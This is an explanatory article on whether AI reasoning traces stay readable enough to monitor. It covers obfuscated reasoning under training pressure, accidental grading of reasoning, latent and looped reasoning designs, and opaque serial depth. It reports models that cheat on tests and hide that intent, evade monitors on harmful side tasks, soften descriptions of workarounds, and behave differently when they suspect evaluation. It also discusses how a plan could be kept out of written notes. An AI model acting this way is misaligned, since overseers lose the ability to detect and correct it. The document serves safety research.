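DeepSeek found more direct evidence that making reasoning more readable can reduce performance. When its researchers added an incentive to keep to one language, readability improved and performance fell, though by their account only slightly.

### Do the strange passages do any work?

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose found that leading reasoning models sometimes write apparent nonsense inside otherwise sound chains. When he removed the illegible parts, the models did considerably worse. Sullivan and Koller take this as a sign that the passages are legible to the model even if not to people.

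Another possibility is that the passages only give the network more parallel computation, like the filler tokens discussed earlier. Deleting text could also confuse a model, because it then has to continue from a chain unlike any it would have written. When Jose sampled the same questions repeatedly, he found that the less legible chains were no more or less likely to be right. If the nonsense were a powerful private code, the chains that used it should probably have done better.

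The explanation matters for predicting how bad the problem will get, but less for someone running a monitor today. She has to decide what to do about an unreadable passage without knowing whether it contains a plan or means nothing.

### Compression

Developers who want cheaper reasoning can subtract a little reward for each token in the chain. Here is how one step might shrink, in an invented example:

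```
The test server still has the old password, so I will reset it before running the tests.
test srv old pw, reset, then run
srv pw2 > go
```

A programmer can read the second line, but the third relies on conventions that only this model has and would not help a monitor determine whether anyone had authorised the reset.

Language models already seem able to compress text until people can't read it. Sullivan and Koller cite work by Zhu and colleagues (2026), who got models to do this by prompting alone, and models could still use the compressed text with little loss. A length penalty would therefore reward an ability the model already has.

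If a length penalty instead taught the model to skip steps, the remaining words would keep their ordinary meanings, but the trace would be incomplete. Korbak and colleagues list length penalties among the forms of training that might make a chain less faithful, but they don't report a case of this. Of the three pressures, compression is the easiest to predict but has the least evidence so far.

### Did the words mean anything in the first place?

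Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University make the more radical claim that the tokens a model writes before its answer need not mean what they appear to mean. In a 2026 position paper, they urge researchers to stop calling these tokens reasoning or thinking traces.

Some of their evidence comes from training on deliberately wrong traces. In one set of experiments, they taught transformers to find paths through mazes by training them on a search record for each maze, followed by the correct path. Models trained with search records from *different* mazes did about as well as models trained with the right ones, and sometimes better. The mismatched records can't have helped by correctly describing how to solve the maze.

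Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked whether the traces that help models most are also the ones people find clearest. They trained four models to answer questions about which events happened at the same time, using several kinds of trace. These included DeepSeek-R1's original reasoning, summaries of it, explanations written afterwards, and short, correct traces produced by an algorithm. Training on R1's original reasoning gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models.

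The researchers then asked people to rate the traces on a five-point scale, for instance on whether they could follow each step without confusion. R1's traces averaged about 3.4, and every other kind scored above 4.2 on every question. People also found R1's traces by far the most demanding and frustrating to read. (The paper gives the number of participants as 125 in one place and 100 in another. Each of them rated only one kind of trace.)

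This study measures reading effort more than meaning. R1's traces are long, while the summaries had to stay under 100 words, and a long text can be exhausting even when every word has its usual meaning. A score of 3.4 is also above the middle of the scale. The better accuracy may be due to length too, since longer traces contain more worked steps for a small model to learn from.

The maze experiments are harder to dismiss. They show that tokens need not mean what they appear to mean, but they don't show that this mismatch occurs in large models trained on human writing. Two experiments on such models suggest that their words mean roughly what they seem to.

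In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested whether the model's reasoning contained a hidden code. Researchers had another model paraphrase 9,000 of the model's chains of thought on mathematics problems, then trained one copy of the underlying base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. The two copies did about equally well. If the chains had carried information in their exact wording or punctuation, paraphrasing would have erased most of it.

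The paraphrasing result alone doesn't answer Kambhampati, because paraphrasing would also do no harm if the content of a chain didn't matter at all. Answering him also requires an experiment that changes the content. Lanham and colleagues replaced 24% with 20% in a model's reasoning about televisions, and the model used the new number and reached a different answer. If rewording a text makes no difference but changing its content does, the text probably affects the model through its ordinary meaning. But the two experiments used different models from different years, so the combined evidence is only suggestive.

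Anthropic's test can detect codes that depend on particular words, but it may miss a private meaning attached to a whole idea. In the earlier example of a model that writes "check the weather" before it looks for an answer key, a paraphraser might write "look up the forecast", and a model trained on the paraphrases could learn the new phrase just as easily. The test also covered only mathematics and used chains from an earlier version of the model.

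### When training grades the reasoning

Unlike drift and compression, which make text harder to read, concealment can leave it fluent. The best-known evidence of concealment comes from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, which Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2025.

One reasoning model, trained on programming tasks with a reward for passing tests, found ways to cheat, such as making the program quit before the tests had run, which the scoring system counted as a pass. A second language model that read the chain of thought caught much more of this cheating than one that saw only the actions, because the first model often wrote that it was going to cheat.

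The researchers then tried what many developers would be tempted to try, and used the monitor's verdict as part of the reward. The model learned to hide its intent, and it still cheated at a significant rate. A simplified version of the incentives, with invented numbers, shows why:

| What the model does on a task it can't solve honestly | Reward for passing | Penalty for the reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
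| Tries honestly and fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cheats and writes nothing about it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty removes the benefit of cheating openly but gives the model no reason to be honest. The model can leave out the incriminating sentence, which makes its reasoning incomplete, or it can describe the cheat in innocent terms, so that "simplify the test setup" comes to mean "skip the tests". Either way, the developer loses the signal that revealed the problem. OpenAI has since committed to not applying such pressure directly to its leading models' reasoning. Korbak, Carroll and Baker warn that this pressure could make reasoning harder to monitor even in models that are poor at controlling their chains of thought on request.

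Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not keep it informative. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025), Drori and colleagues trained models against monitors that could see only the final output, and the chains of thought still became less revealing. One reason they give is that the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to write harmless-looking answers may start to write harmless-looking reasoning too. The other is that a harmless-looking chain makes a harmless-looking answer more likely to follow, so training that rewards the answer also reinforces the chain. They reduced the effect by separating the reasoning from the output, for example by having a different model write each.

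Korbak and colleagues describe even less direct ways training can influence the reasoning. If the people who rate a model's answers can also see its reasoning, their reactions to it may affect the reward. Developers may also use a monitor to find tasks that allow cheating, and then fix them. Over several rounds of training, the cheats most likely to survive are those the monitor missed, even though no single model is penalized for its reasoning.

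### Accidental grading

Two leading developers have acknowledged grading their models' reasoning by mistake. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which accompanied Claude Mythos Preview in April, disclosed an error that gave the reward code access to the model's chain of thought. It affected about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, in operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

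Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that it affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In one test, a model has to complete a harmful side task while a monitor reads its reasoning. With long chains of thought, earlier models almost never succeeded undetected, while Mythos Preview did so about 4% of the time. The error probably isn't the whole explanation, since it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which usually revealed the side task when they reasoned at length.

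It wasn't Anthropic's first such mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, lists a separate error in Opus 4.6, which affected less than 0.01% of samples, and an earlier case in Claude Opus 4. Redwood estimates that someone who inspected 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have caught the 8% error. The chance that none of the 100 samples would show it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have missed the smaller error about 99% of the time. For errors of that size, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning and checks whether the reward changes.

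In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had not avoided the problem, although the same article had congratulated it on apparently doing so. OpenAI had built a system to detect this kind of grading, run it on past training, and found that language models used as graders had read the chains of thought of several of its released models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the training attempts.

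OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small, because seeing the reasoning had made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores had stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the monitorability score unaffected.

OpenAI shared a draft with outside reviewers. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with the draft, and estimates that its evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about what these checks can't detect. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected attempts, the model mentioned wanting power for itself, and the grader marked it down for that and nothing else. That would be only 15 attempts in every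 million (1.5% × 0.1%), too few to show up in the average scores. But the training run may have been large enough for even these few to teach the model to stop mentioning it. The monitorability score could stay the same, since the rest of the reasoning would be unchanged.

Redwood puts the chance that the error suppressed anything of this kind at perhaps 3%. Even if it did, a monitor would probably still notice the model planning a harmful act. But the developer would have lost an early warning about the model's goals, before the model acted on them.

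Accidents like these may not be the main pressure on models' reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models reveal less in their chains of thought than OpenAI's models do. He suspects that most of the difference comes from the spillover that Drori and colleagues studied, because Claude doesn't distinguish sharply between thinking and answering. The effects of past training can also carry over, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both trained new models partly on text from older ones. Anthropic traces Mythos Preview's lineage back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A developer that removes a grading error today may therefore still train its next model on reasoning that the error shaped.

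## How does latent reasoning work, and how much does it hide?

Reinforcement learning, length penalties and grading errors can all spoil a chain of thought, but a standard transformer still has to write one to complete a long calculation. A developer can remove that requirement by changing the network.

At the end of a forward pass, the top layer holds a vector of several thousand numbers. An ordinary model uses that vector to give every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks one token. The next pass starts from that token instead of the vector, so a lot of information can be lost. Huginn, a research model described below, has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so one token conveys at most 16 bits. Its vector has 5,280 numbers, which take up 84,480 bits at 16 bits each. Much of that space may hold nothing useful, but latent reasoning designs try to use it by letting the network keep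 working on the vector without first reducing it to a token.

### Coconut: feeding the hidden state back

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, made about the simplest change that would do this. They called their method Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought":

```
ordinary model:  hidden state → probabilities → one token → next pass
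Coconut:         hidden state → next pass
```

After reading the question, the model runs a fixed number of passes in this way without writing anything. A special marker then switches it back to ordinary writing.

Nobody has a collection of correct hidden thoughts to train a model on, so the researchers began with written solutions and removed the steps a few at a time. One of their problems concerns John, who cuts his grass to 2 inches, lets it grow half an inch a month until it reaches 4 inches, and pays $100 for each cut. How much does he pay per year? Here is how the training example changes, with each dot standing for one vector:

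```
stage 0   4−2=2   2/0.5=4   12/4=3   100×3=300   answer: 300
stage 1   ● ●     2/0.5=4   12/4=3   100×3=300   answer: 300
stage 2   ● ●     ● ●       12/4=3   100×3=300   answer: 300
stage 3   ● ●     ● ●       ● ●      100×3=300   answer: 300
stage 4   ● ●     ● ●       ● ●                  answer: 300
```

Training scores the model only on the text that remains, so the first two vectors don't have to represent 4 − 2 = 2 as long as they help the model predict what comes later. The training algorithm can also trace an error in the answer back through all six vectors and adjust how the network produced each one. It can't do this through written tokens, because the choice of a token can't be adjusted by a small amount. Training therefore directly pushes the vectors to be useful to the next pass, whether or not a person could interpret them.

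The main experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on school mathematics problems (GSM8k) and two sets of logic puzzles. The puzzles use invented words, as in "every terpus is a brimpus", and the model has to find a chain of such statements that leads from a named individual to the right category. ProsQA has more false trails than ProntoQA. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
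|---|---|---|---|
| Writes out its steps | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Trained only on questions and answers | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut's training stages, but no vectors | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |

Hao and colleagues explain the large gain on ProsQA by arguing that a vector can hold several possible next steps at once, whereas a written chain can follow only one. In one puzzle, they made the model continue in words after its first vector, and the most probable next step was "lempus", at 0.33. When it continued in words after the second vector, the most probable was "rorpus", at 0.87, which lies along a different branch. They compare this to a breadth-first search, which explores all the branches a little way before following any to the end.

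The bottom row of the table weakens that explanation. For that version, the researchers removed the written steps in the same stages but put nothing in their place, and the model still solved 95.5% of the ProsQA puzzles. Most of the gain seems to come from the training schedule, and GPT-2 could apparently solve these puzzles within its ordinary layers. Hao and colleagues themselves suggest that computing capacity may not be what limits models on the logic puzzles.

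School mathematics is a better test of the vectors. They raised accuracy there from 21.6% to 34.1%, while identical "pause" tokens in the same positions raised it only to 24.1%, which fits the earlier point that filler tokens can't carry intermediate results. But the model that wrote out its steps still did best, at 42.9%.

Coconut took 0.09 seconds per mathematics problem, compared with 0.26 for written reasoning, but it was hard to train. When the researchers used three vectors per step instead of two, accuracy fell slightly and varied more between runs. The model also had to learn from written solutions before it could reason without them. When they skipped the gradual stages and started training at the last one, accuracy on GSM8k was 14.4%, no better than without any reasoning. The gains were smaller on bigger models. Llama 3.2-3B went from 26.0% without written reasoning to 31.7% with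 Coconut, and Llama 3-8B from 42.2% to 43.6%. Hao and colleagues think heavier training on language may make the switch to latent reasoning harder.

A person checking the finished model's work on John's lawn would see only the question and the number 300. A model stopped at stage 3 might be more misleading, because it would write 100×3=300, which is correct and easy to follow, but the reader couldn't tell where the 3 came from.

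Some later methods keep a closer link to the written steps. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes one of these, CODI. It trains a model's hidden states at certain steps to match those of a model that writes its reasoning, but the reader still gets only the vectors.

### Recurrent depth: running the same layers again

Instead of passing the hidden state on to the next position, a network can work on it for longer before it writes each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn to do this. It has only eight layers. Two of them turn the text into vectors, four form a core that runs repeatedly, and two turn the result into probabilities for the next token. The core starts from random numbers, and each time it runs, it receives both its own previous output and the original text vectors. With 32 loops,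 the calculation passes through

2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers

before the model writes a single token.

The researchers trained Huginn from scratch, without special examples, to predict the next token in 800 billion tokens of text, with a large share of code and mathematics. They varied the number of loops at random around an average of 32 so that the model would work at different depths. To save memory, they adjusted the core using only its last eight loops.

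The first two attempts to train the model failed. In one, the hidden states for all the tokens in a text became nearly identical. In the other, the model learned not to use the previous loop's output, so 32 loops were no better than one. The third attempt, with different normalization and a lower learning rate, worked.

The finished model has 3.5 billion parameters, or weights, and performs better with more loops. On GSM8k, with worked examples in the prompt, it answered no questions correctly with one loop and 34.8% correctly with 32. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a passage, it came close to its best score with eight loops.

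It is harder to say whether looping is a good use of computing power. Geiping and colleagues trained a second model that ran the core only once. After 180 billion tokens, it scored 1.8% on GSM8k, while Huginn, the looped model, scored 9.0% at the same stage. But Huginn had done far more computation on each token. Over its whole training, it used nearly as much computation as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters would have. OLMo 2, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters, scored 61.9% on the same test, although it had trained on five times as much text.

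The 34.8% also reflects both loops and written reasoning, because Huginn loops before each token and then writes the token as usual. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested whether the loops could replace the writing, and found that the model did significantly worse on GSM8k when told not to write out its steps. The paper also looked inside the loops for an orderly series of intermediate results and found little sign of one, though its methods could have missed it.

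Huginn hides less than Coconut does because it still needs readable written steps, although more can happen between one token and the next. When Geiping and colleagues let the model stop looping once another loop hardly changed its prediction, it used an average of 3.5 more loops per token on moral scenarios than on high school mathematics. Counting the loops would show how long the model had worked on a token, but not what it had been doing.

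### Later designs

Later looped models have mostly used fewer loops. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, introduced Ouro, which has 1.4 billion or 2.6 billion parameters and runs its whole stack of layers up to four times. They trained it on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn, and report that the two sizes match ordinary models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks.

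Ouro learns when to stop looping. After each loop, a small component estimates the probability that the model should stop there, and the model stops once the cumulative probability passes a threshold. If the estimates after the first two loops are 0.3 and 0.4, the cumulative probability is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6) = 0.58, so a model with a threshold of 0.5 stops after the second loop. The researchers had to reward variety in these estimates during training because the model otherwise drifted towards always using all four loops.

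In controlled experiments, looped and ordinary networks stored about the same amount of knowledge, roughly two bits per parameter, but the looped networks were much better at combining facts. Zhu and colleagues also claim that Ouro's reasoning is more faithful than a written chain of thought, because its intermediate states agree better with its final output. In terms of the four tests, they claim that the trace is operative. That is plausible, but the trace is not readable because it is a series of vectors.

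*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports that the larger Ouro model, after further training, scored 26.7% on the 2026 AIME, a hard mathematics competition. Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with more parameters but less computation per token, scored 3.3%. The two models had received different kinds of reinforcement learning, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to Ouro's loops.

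*Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares looped models, called Loopie, with ordinary transformers pretrained using the same amount of computation, a comparison that Huginn lacked. Loopie did better at every scale tested. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that each token passes through only a few of many alternative blocks. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) says such models usually use two loops and increases the number to between 9 and 12, in models with about 100 million to 1.7 billion parameters. With equal training computation, the gains lasted up to five loops. These results make looping seem practical, but the models whose sizes are given here are all tiny compared with the leading ones.

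Looping appeals to developers mainly because it adds depth without a matching increase in the number of weights to store, as *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) explains. A looped model can also spend more computation on hard tokens than on easy ones, and it may need to write out less of its reasoning. Geiping and colleagues also hope that latent reasoning will capture things people find hard to put into words, such as spatial thinking.

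However, looping slows the model's responses, because each loop has to wait for the one before it. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), standard software also stores a separate set of attention data for every loop, and with too many loops this data takes up enough memory to make many designs impractical on small devices. Coconut is slow to train. An ordinary model can process every token of a training text at once, because the text already exists, but Coconut can't compute its third vector until it has the second.

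Other designs combine hidden reasoning with visible text. A full-bandwidth transformer writes tokens but also passes a vector from each position to the next, so its hidden reasoning can continue across an entire document. A monitor could still read the chain of thought, but the model would no longer need to write its intermediate results there. Diffusion language models start with masked or scrambled text and refine many tokens together over several rounds. Some pass only text from one round to the next, while others, including Google's DiffusionGemma, also pass vectors.

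### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers doesn't work well for comparing these designs, because people disagree about what a layer is. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed a more exact measure, called opaque serial depth, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a network's calculation into simple operations with at most two inputs, such as one addition, and count the operations on the longest path that doesn't pass through anything readable.

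Operations that can happen at the same time don't add to the depth. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because a network can combine them in pairs, like the cup instructions earlier. Adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

There are usually many ways to break down a calculation, and the definition uses the shallowest one that isn't absurdly large. Without the size restriction, a giant table listing the answer to every possible input would make any network count as shallow. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest breakdown in general, so the published figures are upper limits on depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated limits from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its limit is only 2.6 times as high.

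A model's design affects the depth of its unreadable computation much more than its size does. In an ordinary transformer, this depth hardly grows as the model writes more text, because the count restarts with every written token. If the model feeds back vectors that nobody can read, the depth is multiplied by the number of times it does so. If it also saves such vectors in permanent memory and builds on them in later sessions, the depth has no fixed limit.

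All of this depends on what counts as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave partly to judgement. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a Redwood Research paper, gives a stricter rule. An output counts as readable if pretraining taught the network to produce human material there, such as text or code, nobody has added new symbols without human meanings, and nobody has trained the network to encode other kinds of data in the output. The last condition rules out a trick in which a developer converts each vector into English-looking text and back so that the system appears to reason in words.

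For an ordinary transformer, their version of the measure comes to roughly

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context length⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, width is the number of values in each hidden vector, and context length is the number of tokens the model can take in. Most of this comes from six large sums in every layer. Three run across the width of the vector. Another runs across the block of artificial neurons, which is usually four times as wide and so takes two more rounds. The attention step needs a sum over about 128 numbers, which takes seven rounds, and a sum over all the positions in the context. The remaining operations add about eight, and 2 + 7 + 8 = 17.

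Take a model with 64 layers, a width of 8,192 (2¹³) and a context of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷). Each layer has a depth of (4 × 13) + 17 + 17 = 86, so the whole model has a depth of 64 × 86 = 5,504. Here is how that compares with other designs of the same width and context length:

| Design | Layers passed through without readable text | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| 64 layers, run once | 64 | 5,504 |
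| 32 layers, run twice | 64 | 5,504 |
| 32 layers, run 32 times | 1,024 | 88,064 |
| 64 layers, with the hidden state fed back for 1,000 passes | 64,000 | 5,504,000 |

A developer can use looping just to store fewer weights, so it doesn't necessarily mean more hidden reasoning. The number of loops affects depth much more than the size of the vectors does. Doubling the vector size would raise the depth of each layer from 86 to 90, while doubling the number of loops would double the total depth.

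Among open-weight models that write out a chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. They don't know the figures for closed models, such as GPT-6 Astra, but would be surprised if any were more than twice as deep as that. The design with 32 loops is about five times as deep as the open-weight maximum, and the design that feeds its state back is more than 300 times as deep.

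The figures in the millions assume that someone scales these ideas up, and the models researchers have built so far have lower figures. Huginn has a width of 5,280 and was trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, so the formula gives 81 per layer and about 10,700 for 32 loops, which is less than for the deepest ordinary models. Coconut used a small network and fed its state back only six times.

A small change can also remove the limit on the length of a hidden chain of steps. In Huginn's standard form, each loop reads what the same loop stored for earlier tokens, so no chain can be longer than 132 layers, however much the model writes. To save memory, Geiping and colleagues also tried storing the results of only a fixed number of loops. If there is room for 16, loop 17 overwrites what loop 1 stored. At the next token, loop 1 reads the result of loop 17, so a hidden chain can continue from one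 token to the next. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that the depth of such a design grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The change needed no retraining and did not hurt performance on a conversation test, and a reader could not detect it from the text.

### What the depth figure misses

A depth of 5,504 steps is only an upper limit on the length of a model's hidden chain of reasoning before it writes a word. Just adding up 8,192 products uses 13 of those steps. DeepSeek-V3 failed on four-step running totals in Sinha and colleagues' test, which suggests that trained networks may use little of the available depth.

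It also ignores how well people can read the text. If reinforcement learning fills a chain of thought with phrases like "ear illusions", or a length penalty shrinks it to a private shorthand, the tokens still count as readable and the depth stays the same. The same is true of a chain of thought that a developer has trained to look innocent. Sheffield and colleagues accepted this limitation because they wanted a figure that a company could work out before training a model, when it is still deciding what to build and cannot know how strange the text will become.

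Training can even remove the written reasoning without changing the depth. Coconut took its gradual stages from a method that deletes the written steps until only the answer is left, without replacing them with vectors. GPT-2 trained that way got 30.0% on GSM8k and 98.2% on ProsQA. Measured by depth, it is no more opaque than when it wrote out every step, yet its reader sees only the answer. It could work without the written steps because the problems were short enough to fit within its layers, and a deeper model could do the same with longer ones.

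The measure can also make a model look worse than it is. DiffusionGemma counts as deep because it passes vectors between rounds, but in the study described earlier it was about as easy to monitor as the ordinary Gemma. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figure is high for its number of layers because of some long chains of very small calculations, which Sheffield and colleagues regard as a flaw in their definition. They are more concerned about Kimi-K3, whose layers pass some information along the text in a partly recurrent way.

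Measuring a model's depth also doesn't show where it learned its skills. Suppose a company trains a very deep model with hidden reasoning, then trains an ordinary model to imitate its written output. The ordinary model has low depth, but it may have picked up abilities it couldn't have learned by itself, such as hiding messages in its chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues therefore want companies to disclose when they train on the output of deep models.

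They recommend reporting depth alongside direct tests of how well monitors work and of no-CoT capability (what a model can solve without writing any intermediate reasoning). Such tests can show how much of its depth a model uses, but a model that fails to solve a problem silently may be unable to do it or may just not be trying.

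## Is reasoning already moving out of the text?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That same week, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, or looping. Many researchers suspected a connection between the looping and the difficulty of monitoring, but senior OpenAI staff said there was little or none.

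### Less writing, less to read

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the two models on the evaluations that Guan and colleagues developed. Sol was the monitor throughout and saw either the chain of thought, the actions and final output, or everything.

When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most chain lengths, mainly because Astra writes less. At the medium effort setting, Astra's chains were much shorter than Sol's, and it more often wrote little or nothing before acting, which leaves any monitor with little to go on. When OpenAI compared chains of equal length, the gap narrowed as the chains got longer. Sol may also find its own style easier to read than Astra's, which would exaggerate the difference.

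In two of the tests, Astra revealed less than Sol even when it wrote as much. One of these tests uses health questions that include a patient's opinion. The opinion changed which answers Astra tended to give, but Astra's chain of thought gave reasons that seemed unrelated to it. Yet Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, so they revealed more about what had influenced them even though the reasoning revealed less.

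Astra also sometimes described its actions in milder terms than Sol did. On impossible programming tasks, Astra often called its workaround a normal way to organise code, whereas Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing a restriction. OpenAI says this isn't necessarily deliberate but is consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning.

Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol. This is partly a real improvement, because Astra was more open in its answers about what had influenced them. But in a test where the model has to leak confidential figures, Astra scored better only because it hid the figures less skilfully. When the monitor could see everything, it still did worse on Astra than on Sol at most of the lengths tested.

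OpenAI concludes that Astra seems to have both less need and less tendency to put its reasoning into words. Korbak and colleagues called these necessity and propensity, and researchers now have a rough measure related to each. *No-CoT capability* is what a model can solve without writing out its reasoning, which shows how much it still needs to write. *CoT controllability* is how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its chain of thought, which gives some idea of how easily it could write something other than what it naturally would.

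### Better alignment scores

Lower monitorability would matter less if the model also behaved better. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within what people have authorised. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

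The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that some of OpenAI's evidence for good alignment comes from reading Astra's chain of thought, which has become less informative. Suppose Sol and Astra each misbehave 100 times, and the monitor catches 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's. Astra would receive half as many flags without behaving any better. These numbers are invented, and such a steep fall in the detection rate seems unlikely for a monitor that also sees actions, but a smaller fall could still account for part of Astra's apparent improvement.

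Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a November study in which OpenAI counted how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real programming sessions OpenAI analysed. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in every setting.

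### Writing to order

Six months before Astra's release, OpenAI had treated models' poor control of their reasoning as good news. Its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, tested 13 reasoning models on standard benchmark questions, each with an added instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words related to the problem. The models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of their chains, depending on the model. They often noted in the chain that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. They did only slightly better when told that someone was monitoring their reasoning.

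This was reassuring because a model that can't keep capital letters out of its reasoning probably can't keep a plan out of it either.

OpenAI found that Astra has much more control over its reasoning chains than Sol or GPT-5.5 Thinking. Among chains of between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI matched the chains by length because longer ones are harder to control. The match is imperfect because Astra writes less than Sol, so its chains of this length may come from harder questions.

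One instruction required the models to alternate capital and small letters throughout. On a physics question, GPT-5.5 spent much of its chain of thought discussing whether and how to comply, then reasoned normally. Sol wrote mostly symbols instead of prose. Astra alternated its letters from the first word, and a person can still follow its physics reasoning with some effort.

Another instruction was to think about anything except the question of who had been known as the "masked man on the white horse". Both older models still wrote the name William Clark in their reasoning. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then gave the right answer. Its chain of thought is readable, but there is no sign that the desk or the mug helped produce the answer. Recalling a name probably requires no written steps, so Astra could use the space for something else.

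Astra seems better able to make its cheating harder to monitor than easier. According to the LessWrong post, when OpenAI asked Astra to make its cheating easier to monitor, the monitor caught no more of it than usual. The post calls this strange, since a person could just write more. This may be because a model can't report steps it has no access to. Asking Claude 3.5 Haiku to be more open about how it added 36 and 59 might not have helped either.

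Controllability is only indirect evidence of danger. These tests measure whether a model follows an instruction, and a model that can disguise its reasoning on request may never do so unprompted. The Russian business site Инк reports that in separate tests for OpenAI's November study, models with more control over their reasoning chains were no better at evading monitors.

### Is Astra hiding its reasoning in code?

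Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to. However, OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning inside ordinary text about something else. Hidden reasoning of this kind would be a worse problem than a short chain of thought, because a monitor could read the whole text and still miss the plan.

In one experiment, OpenAI asked Astra to solve an extra mathematics problem alongside its main task and to keep a monitor from noticing. Astra could solve the problems, but a monitor looking for unrelated mathematics always found the working. OpenAI infers that if a harmful task needs written reasoning, Astra probably can't hide it, so the risk may largely be limited to tasks Astra can do without writing.

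The LessWrong post accepts the result as evidence against a reliable secret code but rejects the wider inference. It compares Astra to a revolutionary who knows the secret police will read his notebook. He can still write train times in it, as long as he keeps the plot in his head. An agent planning to misuse a payment system could likewise write pages of accurate notes on how the system works. The task as a whole would need written reasoning, but the part that revealed its purpose might not.

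Mathematics is also a favourable case for the monitor, because the working for a long calculation is easy to recognise and the monitor had a known target. By contrast, an agent's notes on a payment system look the same whether it intends to repair the system or steal from it.

Even if OpenAI is right about the limit, the set of tasks that a model can do without writing is not fixed.

### How much can Astra do without writing?

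The UK's AISI measures how much reasoning a model can do outside the text by having it solve mathematics problems without written working. It expresses the difficulty of the problems the model can solve as the time they would take a student who does well in mathematics competitions. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's study of 2 December, gives an estimate of about 40 minutes for Astra. No model AISI had tested before Astra exceeded about 6 minutes.

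This suggests that Astra can use its hidden states to do a good deal of work that earlier models had to write down. That work need not amount to forty minutes of human reasoning, since a student might spend most of that time on false starts or on arithmetic that a network can do in parallel.

The figure may be too high. AISI had already tested Astra before its release, and its estimate then was about 30 minutes, by the LessWrong post's interpretation. AISI warned at the time that contamination might have inflated that result, meaning that Astra might have seen some of the problems during training. This concern is especially serious for a test without written working, because a model can recall an answer without any intermediate steps, which could look exactly like silent reasoning. AISI also had little time for the September test.

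The post estimates that Astra's general capability alone would have put it at 5 to 9 minutes. Thirty minutes is more than three times the top of that range.

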